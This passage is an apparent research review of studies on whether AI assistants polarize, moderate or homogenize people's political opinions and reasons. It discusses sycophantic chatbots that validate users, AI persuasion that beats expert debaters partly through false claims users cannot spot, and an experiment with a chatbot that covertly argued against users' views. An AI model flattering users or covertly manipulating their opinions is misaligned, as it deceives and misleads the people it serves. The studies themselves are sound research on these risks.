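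This calculation treats a short conversation as if it had continued until the user's opinion settled, and it assumes both versions were equally persuasive. It can't recover the slope from the number of arguments on each side, because a count doesn't measure the stance they conveyed.

### Sycophancy and political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported results much closer to what the experts expected. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

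*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an unprompted GPT-4o, a version told to validate their perspective, or a version told to question it, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third tested facts and validation separately. One-sided facts caused most of the increase in extremity, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

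The chatbot that made people more extreme had special instructions to agree with them, which may explain why the two sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on attitudes. The results are easier to compare in a table with a separate row for each kind of assistant.

| Assistant, compared with a control group | Choices in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues |
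|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Closer together | No effect |
| Told to support the user | No clear effect | More extreme |
| Told to challenge the user | Not tested | Less extreme |

In both columns, added sycophancy makes people's views more extreme. The headline findings conflict because the studies used different comparison groups, which also explains why they disagree about what people like. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, so people may like some agreement but not ever more of it.

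The difference in topic may explain why an ordinary assistant made choices more similar but left political attitudes unchanged. Someone with strong views on abortion has probably heard the main arguments against them many times, so an ordinary assistant has less to add than it does for a participant estimating a tax bill, who has no such history. The comparison group doesn't explain the different results. The formula for the outcome is also unlikely to be the reason, because if both sides become more extreme in their own direction, the gap between them widens too.

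Conlon and Schwardmann found similar effects in moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks were decisions such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and few people's identity depends on that. They suggest that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects that touch people's identity or ego.

The effects of topic and outcome are hard to separate because most of one study's tasks involved real payments, while the other study asked for attitudes on familiar political disputes. Participants may also have answered political questions partly to show which side they were on, and the instructions to agree may have differed in strength. An experiment could separate topic from outcome by asking users of the same assistants both kinds of question about both kinds of topic.

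Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, talking to a sycophantic AI system made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. But as Conlon and Schwardmann note, the comparison was with an AI system designed not to be sycophantic, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been more willing to make peace if they had consulted no AI.

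### AI, people and plain text with the same arguments

None of these studies tested a human partner, but the second of two experiments in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) did. Both experiments used chatbots instructed to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. In the model's terms, these chatbots had a slope of 0 and a neutral point of 4.

The first experiment compared such a chatbot with a "neutral" one. In December 2024, 811 Americans discussed US support for Ukraine with one of the two for up to six minutes. Walter chose three measures of polarization in advance. The chatbot reduced people's average distance from the centre by 0.39 points relative to the neutral one, or about 20 percentage points according to the paper's summary. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58, but did not change in the control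 group. The distributions of final answers also differed significantly between the two groups.

Even so, the vast majority of people in both groups gave the same answer before and after, so the average shift of 0.39 came from a minority and does not describe a typical user well. The "neutral" chatbot was instructed to validate participants' opinions and strengthen their confidence in them. The experiment therefore compares a moderating assistant with a sycophantic one, and cannot show how either compares with no conversation.

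The second experiment, in August 2025, was about whether the US should reduce immigration. Participants talked to a moderating chatbot, talked to a person from the other side of the debate, or read a list of arguments. The human persuaders received the same list and could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion. They were told not to reveal their goal.

Walter summarises the result as a reduction in polarization of roughly 10 percentage points in each group, with no significant difference between groups. The reduction was significant in the text group (p < 0.001) and the chatbot group (p = 0.016), but not in the human conversation group (p = 0.143). The experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the groups, so it doesn't prove that the three work equally well.

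The 10-point change is hard to interpret because the experiment had no untreated group. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so measurement error alone would move some participants' scores closer to it. The three groups can still be compared with one another, because this problem affects all of them.

The human conversations also changed the persuaders. Their average distance from the centre fell from 1.87 to 1.75, but they came to understand the other side less and feel slightly more negative about it. A chatbot isn't part of the population whose opinions are being measured, so a comparison that counts only the people being persuaded misses the effect of human conversations on the persuader.

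The chatbot had a small advantage in how people saw their opponents. It raised agreement that people on the other side share one's moral values by 2.9 points out of 100, while the text and the human conversation both reduced understanding of the other side. But this did not make participants more generous, and all three groups gave an average of 20 to 25 cents out of a dollar to someone with the opposing opinion.

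### Experts against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was clearly more persuasive than expert humans. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a persuader argued by text for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The control group discussed a neutral, non-political topic with ChatGPT.

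| Human persuader | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI persuader and studying what it would have written in their place. The extra training raised their effect by one point, which was not statistically significant, and left AI 4.1 points ahead.

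The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over them disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of about human length at human speed.

The likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen averages are a small sample, and the more persuasive groups may have differed in other ways. But participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on its arguments and informativeness, while its ratings for enjoyment and understanding fell about half as much.

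The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, so information that brings people's opinions closer together may be false.

These findings are compatible with Walter's, although the headline results differ. Walter gave the chatbot, the people and the readers the same arguments, which removed most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified. The chatbot made more arguments than the human persuaders, a median of five against three, but each additional argument was associated with less movement towards the centre. That may be because the chatbot kept arguing with people who weren't persuaded, or because its extra arguments added little new.

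Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards an assigned position, which mainly shows how the centre of opinion shifts, but their data also give one clue about spread. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, and 3.7 points at the 75th. Two such people would end up 5 points closer together after talking to AI than after talking to human persuaders. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. They would also be converging on whatever position the persuader was told to argue for, so someone who thinks that position is wrong would have no reason to welcome the convergence.

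The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence. Conversations can evidently change small real decisions as well as questionnaire answers.

### One persuader is not a group

These experiments compare an assistant with one person at a time, and that person usually has a goal and a supply of arguments. People in a group discussion may not be trying to persuade anyone. So an AI system that is more persuasive than a champion debater may still change opinions less than a moderated group discussion does.

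No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either a private assistant or a deliberating group. The closest substitute, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), compares results across separate studies. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models, or discussed travel if they were in the control group. The paper compares the changes in their opinions with those in four earlier Deliberative Polls, including the Dallas weekend, on the same 65 proposals.

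The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the models were not instructed to persuade. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had after deliberation, but the spread of opinion did not. On the political questions, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the AI conversations but fell by 0.13 after deliberation. On questions about AI policy, it rose by 0.10 after the AI conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 after deliberation and barely changed after the AI conversations.

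This is the best available evidence that a private assistant reduces disagreement less than good deliberation does. It is not strong evidence that assistants polarize people, because the rise in the spread of opinion compared with people who had only discussed travel was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not confirm it.

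People may also have moved in different directions for reasons unrelated to their starting opinions. If opinions have a standard deviation of 2.8 and each person then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard deviation of opinions rises to 2.91, about the increase in the study. Random movement would leave the average gap between the parties unchanged, as it was in the study, whereas sycophancy should have widened the gap wherever the parties disagreed.

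The comparison with the polls also has weaknesses. The participants came from different samples, some of the polls took place several years earlier, and poll participants spent a weekend with moderators and expert panels, compared with ten minutes of text conversation with the assistant. The difference in spread could come from the assistant, the time spent or the briefing papers.

Two other experiments combine AI with discussion but don't compare their effects. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) assigned people to AI-guided reflection, a static alternative or a control condition before they all deliberated in groups. Their opinions moved by almost the same amount in total, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively, so the AI preparation didn't noticeably change how far people moved. Because every group had a human discussion, the experiment can't isolate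 the effect of discussion on their opinions.

In the other experiment, by Song and colleagues, the opposing chatbot changed the most opinions, even though participants trusted it less than the other chatbots and thought it communicated worse. People's ratings of an assistant are therefore a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions.

A direct test would assign people to discuss the same question, with the same briefing and for the same length of time, either with an assistant or in a mixed group of residents. Each group counts as one observation, so a thousand people in groups of 13 would provide about 77 observations, compared with a thousand if they each talked privately with an assistant. The group discussions would therefore need many more participants for equal precision.

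### Threats to validity

Participants may guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. Walter cites research that puts the typical effect of such guessing at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the Ukraine chatbot. To test for it, Walter invited the participants about a month later to a survey that looked like an unrelated study, under another researcher's name. About 70% took part, and the chatbot's effect was still significant. The convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is closer in size to the typical effect of guessing. However, most tasks involved real payments, and the choices of participants who used the more sycophantic assistant did not converge, even though they had the same reasons to please the researchers.

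Knowing about their partner can also affect people's responses before the conversation starts. Walter had to tell some participants that they would talk to a real person. At the first questionnaire, their feelings about opponents already differed from the other groups'. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by not saying whether the partner was human. That makes the messages easier to compare, but it differs from ordinary use of ChatGPT, where people know they are talking to a machine.

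Most of these studies measured opinions only minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A forecast that treats the immediate shift from a single conversation as permanent would therefore be several times too large, although repeated conversations might renew the effect.

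The experiments also assign topics that users would normally choose themselves. If people consulted assistants mainly on questions where the answers polarize them, the experiments would understate the polarization. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants whether they would rather use the assistant for the current task or save it for a later one. Participants didn't favour tasks in which the assistant pushed them apart. They wanted it more for complex tasks and those with a right answer, and less for moral ones. However, they were choosing among 30 prepared tasks, so the test doesn't cover questions people come up with themselves, such as one about abortion after an argument with a relative.

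Finally, the participants were paid. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a bonus for engaged, on-topic conversations and required participants to talk for at least two and a half minutes, while Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone who asks about the street closure while waiting for a bus may read only the first two lines of the answer. In the American sample in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 59% held a four-year degree, compared with 34% of US adults. Its frequent AI users converged more than the others, so the results don't suggest that heavy users are the most vulnerable. But every participant had volunteered for online research, and people who would never do so may respond differently to an assistant.

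## From experiments to a whole population

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to have a particular conversation and measure the effect. In a town, most residents may never have that conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take account of both steps in persuasion: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. An experiment with assigned conversations measures only acceptance. The simplest way to add the other step is to multiply:

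population shift = u × n × s × r

In this formula, u is the share of people who use the assistant, n is the average number of conversations a user has about the issue, s is the effect of one conversation, and r is the fraction of that effect that remains when researchers measure it. Suppose half the town uses an assistant and one user in ten asks it once about the street closure. Each conversation moves the user by 0.2 standard deviations, and 40% of that effect remains a month later. The town's average then moves by 0.004 standard deviations, a fiftieth of the initial effect of one conversation.

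This product equals the shift in average opinion only if every conversation pushes opinion in the same direction. If the assistant pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, the average may not move at all, and most of the effect is on how far apart opinions are.

### How often people bring politics to an assistant

The least certain number in the formula is n. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) estimated how often people raise politics. Two language models classified users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three collections, covering 2023 to 2025. Overall, 3.9% had political content, but the share varied widely between collections.

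| Collection | How the conversations became public | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a public ChatGPT service agreed to their release | 3.18 million | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Users of a model-comparison site accepted its terms | 0.99 million | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | Users published links to their own conversations | 0.13 million | 18.7% | 27.8% |

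Zu warns that the collections are "not probability samples of AI users, voters, or citizens". The last row shows how much selection can matter, since conversations that people choose to publish are far more likely to be about politics. The overall figure of 3.9% depends mainly on how large each collection is, so it can't be used to estimate the habits of a town or a country.

Zu's definition of politics is also broad enough to include asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations. Zu also found that the classifier was more likely to include borderline messages than to miss political ones. But politics came up more often in longer WildChat conversations, in 2.6% of those with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more, so its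 share of all messages is probably higher than its share of conversations.

Most of the political messages were practical. Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7% of them, help with writing in 13.0%, and help with a document in 11.8%. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

In more than nine tenths of WildChat's political conversations, the user did not take a position, so the assistant had no stated view to mirror. Unless the assistant infers the user's politics from the wording or from stored conversations, its answers to such questions should have a response slope near 0. In a model of opinion spread, its neutral point would then matter more than its sycophancy.

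How often users take political positions can change quickly. Zu compared American users' conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. The share of political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. The positions also became more extreme. Outside the United States, politics came up slightly more often, but the rate at which users took a position did not clearly change.

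The rise was just as large in American conversations about political topics other than the election, so more people asking about the result doesn't fully explain it. Traffic, conversation length and the languages people used didn't change suddenly at that moment. People became readier to state an opinion, but the logs don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. An assistant that mirrors its users' opinions would have had more of them to mirror that week than in an ordinary week.

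### An estimate for one issue

Converting these shares into conversations per person requires a rate of use. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user per week. The rest of this example relies on assumptions. If a conversation contains five user messages, the average user has about 41 conversations in eight weeks. At 3.9%, 1.6 of them are political. If one in ten political conversations is about the street closure, the average user has 0.16 conversations about it.

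Suppose each of these moved the user by 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for one conversation, and the effect didn't fade. Users would move by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, and if half the residents were users, the town's average opinion would move by 0.03. An ordinary answer about the closure probably has a much smaller effect than a deliberate attempt to persuade, so the true shift should be smaller.

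The average of 0.16 also doesn't show how unevenly people use assistants. One resident may discuss the closure every evening while most never mention it. If effects simply add up, the same number of conversations moves the town's average equally far whether they are spread evenly or concentrated among a few residents, but in the second case those few can move a long way from their neighbours.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued back

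A field experiment can measure exposure and effect together, because participants decide what to talk about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

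Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

The covert effect is less than a tenth of the effect of openly persuasive conversations. Rare exposure could explain the whole difference, because the result would be about the same if participants had received, on average, the equivalent of a tenth of an openly persuasive conversation. But covert arguments may also be weaker, since a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend ten minutes on the subject. Comparing the two effects can't separate these explanations.

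The sample is also too small to measure a shift of 0.034 precisely. If the three groups were equal in size and answers before and after correlated at 0.8, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 0.05 either side of the estimate. On those assumptions, the true effect could be zero or more than twice the reported one, but it would still be far below 0.36.

The experiment tested a chatbot built to disagree, and every group used a chatbot. It therefore can't show how using an ordinary assistant for eight weeks affects people's opinions compared with using none. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a longitudinal field experiment, identifies the same gap. It says that assistants might moderate people's views or mirror them, and that no long-running field experiment had adequately tested either possibility.

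### From an average shift to a change in spread

Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents towards each other. The calculation that follows is an illustration rather than one of Kalla's results. Assume that opinions follow a normal distribution centred on the midpoint of the scale, that everyone moves the same distance d towards the midpoint, and that anyone who reaches it stops there. The average does not change. With d in standard deviations, the variance falls to approximately

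1 − 1.6d + d²

times its original value, where 1.6 is twice the average distance from the midpoint. Stopping people at the midpoint lowers the result slightly when d is large. A shift of 0.034 then cuts the standard deviation by about 3%, and a shift of 0.36 cuts it by about 26%.

The next table shows what happens when only part of the town has this experience and the rest stay where they are.

| Share of the town exposed | Fall in standard deviation, covert argument (0.034) | Fall in standard deviation, one open conversation (0.36) |
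|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 26% |

About 12% of the town would have to have one open conversation to narrow opinion as much as a covert chatbot that everyone used for eight weeks. But according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal Science, only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI system. At that rate, the open conversation would narrow the town's spread of opinion by about 0.2%.

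If most people are on one side, arguing against each person's view shifts the average as well as narrowing the spread. In a town whose average lies one standard deviation above the midpoint, the covert chatbot would lower the average by 0.023 standard deviations and reduce the spread by 1.6%.

The other assumption is that everyone moves equally far. Suppose a fifth of the people moved 1.8 standard deviations and the others didn't move. The average shift would again be 0.36, but many of those who moved would end up on the other side of the midpoint, and the town's standard deviation would rise by about 4%. The shift among Kalla's participants was equivalent to 21 points on a yes-or-no question, which suggests that many of them did change sides. To find out how far the spread fell, a researcher would have to compare the whole distribution of answers in each group.

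### What happened on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to find an effect in population data. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored each text from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases. They then compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, using the same months a year earlier as a control.

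They report that liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and conservative-leaning authors more conservative, each by about 0.003. This is tiny on a scale that spans two points, but most comments score close to zero. They estimate that such a shift would move the median comment on either side into that side's most extreme 30%.

The result looks different when the two years are separated. In this table, a negative number is a move in the liberal direction.

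| Change from the first three months to the next three | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23, when ChatGPT appeared | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Difference, the reported effect | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |

Opinions on the forum hardly moved in the year ChatGPT appeared. Almost all of the reported polarization comes from the comparison with the control year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

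Measurement error could have caused that movement. Wang and colleagues classified commenters as liberal or conservative using their comments from June to the start of December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the control year. Someone who happened to use a few conservative phrases that autumn would count as a conservative, and would on average look more moderate in the winter without having changed their mind. This drift would already have happened by autumn 2022. It should be stronger for people who comment rarely, because an average of a few comments is less reliable. The reported effect is about four times as large for them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their greater use of ChatGPT.

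As a check, they also repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up launch dates and found no trend towards polarization. But the sorting period ended almost exactly a year before the real launch, so the error would appear around the time of the launch and look like an effect of ChatGPT. Sorting authors by comments from before both comparison periods would largely remove the problem.

Another part of the study does not depend on the control year. Replies that a detector classified as AI-written leaned towards the view in the post they answered, whichever side the person replying was on. Sycophancy would produce this pattern, but the detector dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly observe who used ChatGPT.

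Hostility in comments fell after the launch. The sorting error can't easily explain this, because the researchers did not sort people by hostility. However, the US midterm elections took place three weeks before the launch, and people may have become less hostile because the elections were over. All these measures also cover only what people posted in public, and a private dialogue may change opinions that people never post.

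No published survey panel appears to track the spread of opinion among the same people as they start to use assistants, and no natural experiment appears to isolate the effect of using them. Evidence from whole populations is therefore too weak to show either polarization or convergence.

### The case for a small effect

Sceptics accept the experimental results, including the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI out-persuades expert humans, but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the price of generating text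 would suggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 US midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, so at most about one in 300 of the voters texted had a long exchange. If each long exchange had the same 21-percentage-point effect as Kalla's open conversation, support among the voters texted would change by less than 0.1 points.

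The text messages are better evidence than the polls. A polling error can have many causes, and the advertisements might have reduced the Republicans' losses without preventing them. Viewers also can't converse with an AI-generated video, so its failure is weak evidence about dialogue. But according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used AI texting mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Even the low response rate is therefore not purely a failure of persuasion.

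An assistant, unlike a campaign, also doesn't have to interrupt people to get their attention, since hundreds of millions of them open ChatGPT every week of their own accord. Kalla's experiment is the sceptics' best evidence because its participants were already using the chatbot, and it still had little effect when it could discuss the topic only after they raised it.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people follow little political news and that AI is more likely to reinforce their existing habits than to change them. It predicts larger effects from governments that control how AI is developed and can build their preferred narratives into it. In the model, such control would set the neutral point without anyone having to start a political argument.

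### Why small shifts could still matter

One reply to the sceptics is that a small shift can decide a close vote. An assistant that raised support for one side by one percentage point among its users would turn a tied referendum into a 51–49 result if every voter used it, or 50.5–49.5 if half did. This applies when the assistant pushes all its users towards the same side. Kalla's chatbot would have led roughly equal numbers of voters on each side to switch, so an evenly divided vote would have remained close to a tie.

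An assistant's lean could change the result of a vote without moving everyone. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which conversations designed to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while there was no evidence that conversations designed to strengthen views did so. An assistant that favours the street closure might therefore have no effect on the closure's supporters but still swing the vote in its favour by persuading a few hesitant opponents.

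Effects may also accumulate. 虎嗅网 argues that even small effects would give platforms great power if one assistant became people's entry point for search, shopping and political information, but adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media. How much the effects accumulate depends on how fast each one fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

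If the effect of each persuasive conversation shrinks to 40% of its size every month, someone who has one such conversation a month will never shift more than 1.7 times as far as they did after the first. The total shift would be larger if fading slowed after the first month, and smaller if later conversations mostly repeated arguments the person already knew.

The same reasoning gives a range for Kalla's covert chatbot, because eight weeks of data can't distinguish an effect that lasts from one that mostly fades each month. If nothing faded, the effects of a year of eight-week periods would add up to 0.22 standard deviations, enough to narrow the spread of opinion by about 17%. If 40% of the effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 0.04.

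The sceptics' focus on persuasion also leaves out practical answers. A shopkeeper who asks how to apply for a delivery permit after the closure may learn from the answer that trade on similar streets recovered within a year. She didn't ask for an opinion and may not notice that she has received an argument. Information requests were about seven times as common as expressions of opinion in Zu's logs, so a slight bias in factual answers could reach many more people than open debate does. Kalla's experiment partly covers this case, since the chatbot could argue whenever the policy came up, but the experiment concerned only one policy.

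### The smallest change that surveys could detect

If assistants narrowed the spread of opinion by 3%, most surveys would not detect it. The table shows the smallest change that a comparison of two surveys would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes simple random samples, normally distributed opinions and, in the last column, a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers.

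| People in each survey | Change in the average (standard deviations), different people | Change in the spread, different people | Change in the spread, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 3% | 1.7% |
| 60,000 | 0.02 | 1.1% | 0.7% |

A survey of 2,000 people could easily detect the effect of one open conversation if everyone had it. It would miss the effect of the covert chatbot about three times in four, even if the whole population used it. If only a quarter used it, the spread would fall by 0.7%, and detecting that change would take about 175,000 respondents per survey if each survey sampled different people. Real surveys need even more, because weighting and uneven sampling make their estimates less precise.

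A larger sample reduces only random error. With millions of comments, the Reddit study could measure shifts of a few ten-thousandths of a point, but the error from sorting authors may be ten times that size. Surveys face a similar problem, since an election or a recession can change the spread of opinion by several percent in the same year that people start using an assistant. Comparing users with non-users removes the effect of events that change both groups equally, but users also influence non-users, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

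## Checking whether reasons and errors become shared

Supporters and opponents of the street closure may keep their positions but start taking their reasons from the same assistant. Residents could also start making the same mistakes on factual questions, such as how much traffic the street carries. Researchers have to measure both changes separately from residents' positions.

### Collecting and comparing reasons

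Suppose researchers randomly assign residents to think about the closure alone, consult an assistant, or discuss it with other residents. Everyone then rates the plan and explains the rating without the assistant open, because otherwise part of the explanation may be the assistant's. If residents answer again a few weeks later, the researchers can see which reasons they still hold.

The next step is to split each explanation into separate arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from each of thousands of essays. The model then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs of main arguments, and each agreed with the model on 93% of them about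 whether the two arguments substantially overlapped.

The share of unique arguments depends on how many people a researcher samples. Suppose three of six residents cite air quality and the other three each give a different reason, so half of the reasons are unique. In a random sample of three, someone who cites air quality has a 30% chance of being the only one to do so, and the expected share of unique reasons rises to 65%. Kim and colleagues therefore compare groups at the same sample size m. For an argument with d matches in a group of n, the chance of having no match in the sample is

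C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The group's score is the average of this chance over all its arguments.

An easier method is to calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings of people's texts, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. But this similarity can fall when the wording changes and the ideas barely do. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors, using several versions of the request. When the request cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés, one embedding-based measure of diversity more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. A study of residents' reasons should therefore count arguments as well as measure similarity.

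### What models write when they get the same question

Much of the evidence on homogenization is about the text that models produce, not what their users think. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

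Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other calling it a thief.

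| Pairs of responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase diversity | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The models mentioned a river in 90% of the original responses about time. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the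 submissions.

Kim and colleagues compared human writers with five leading models. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate, which ended in 2018, and gave the models the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from Boston Review, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

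The gap between ordinary residents and models is probably smaller, because the newspaper invited its writers, and editors have good reason to choose people who will disagree in interesting ways. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument per debate, which leaves out any variation among that model's answers.

Their results on supporting arguments are more relevant to a town in which people keep their positions. In the 16 debates where several people and all five models defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The researchers then gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and a sketch of the writer's background. Only 18.4% of the supporting arguments that a single model wrote for different people were unique. So an assistant can adapt to each user's position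 and style and still give like-minded users much the same reasons.

The models' supporting arguments also tended to be more general. Human writers more often named a specific case or concrete measure, like the shopkeeper who knows her deliveries arrive before seven. However, these tests used a standard prompt. Real users word their questions differently and mention their own circumstances, so the answers they receive probably vary more.

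### What people write and think with an assistant's help

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models pass this narrowness on to their users' language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. Models learn to predict the next word, which favours common expressions and viewpoints, and users absorb these. Developers also increasingly train new models on text from earlier ones, which can reinforce the pattern. In one experiment the review cites, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write essays about subjects such as food wrote more like Americans. In another, people who used ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were less varied.

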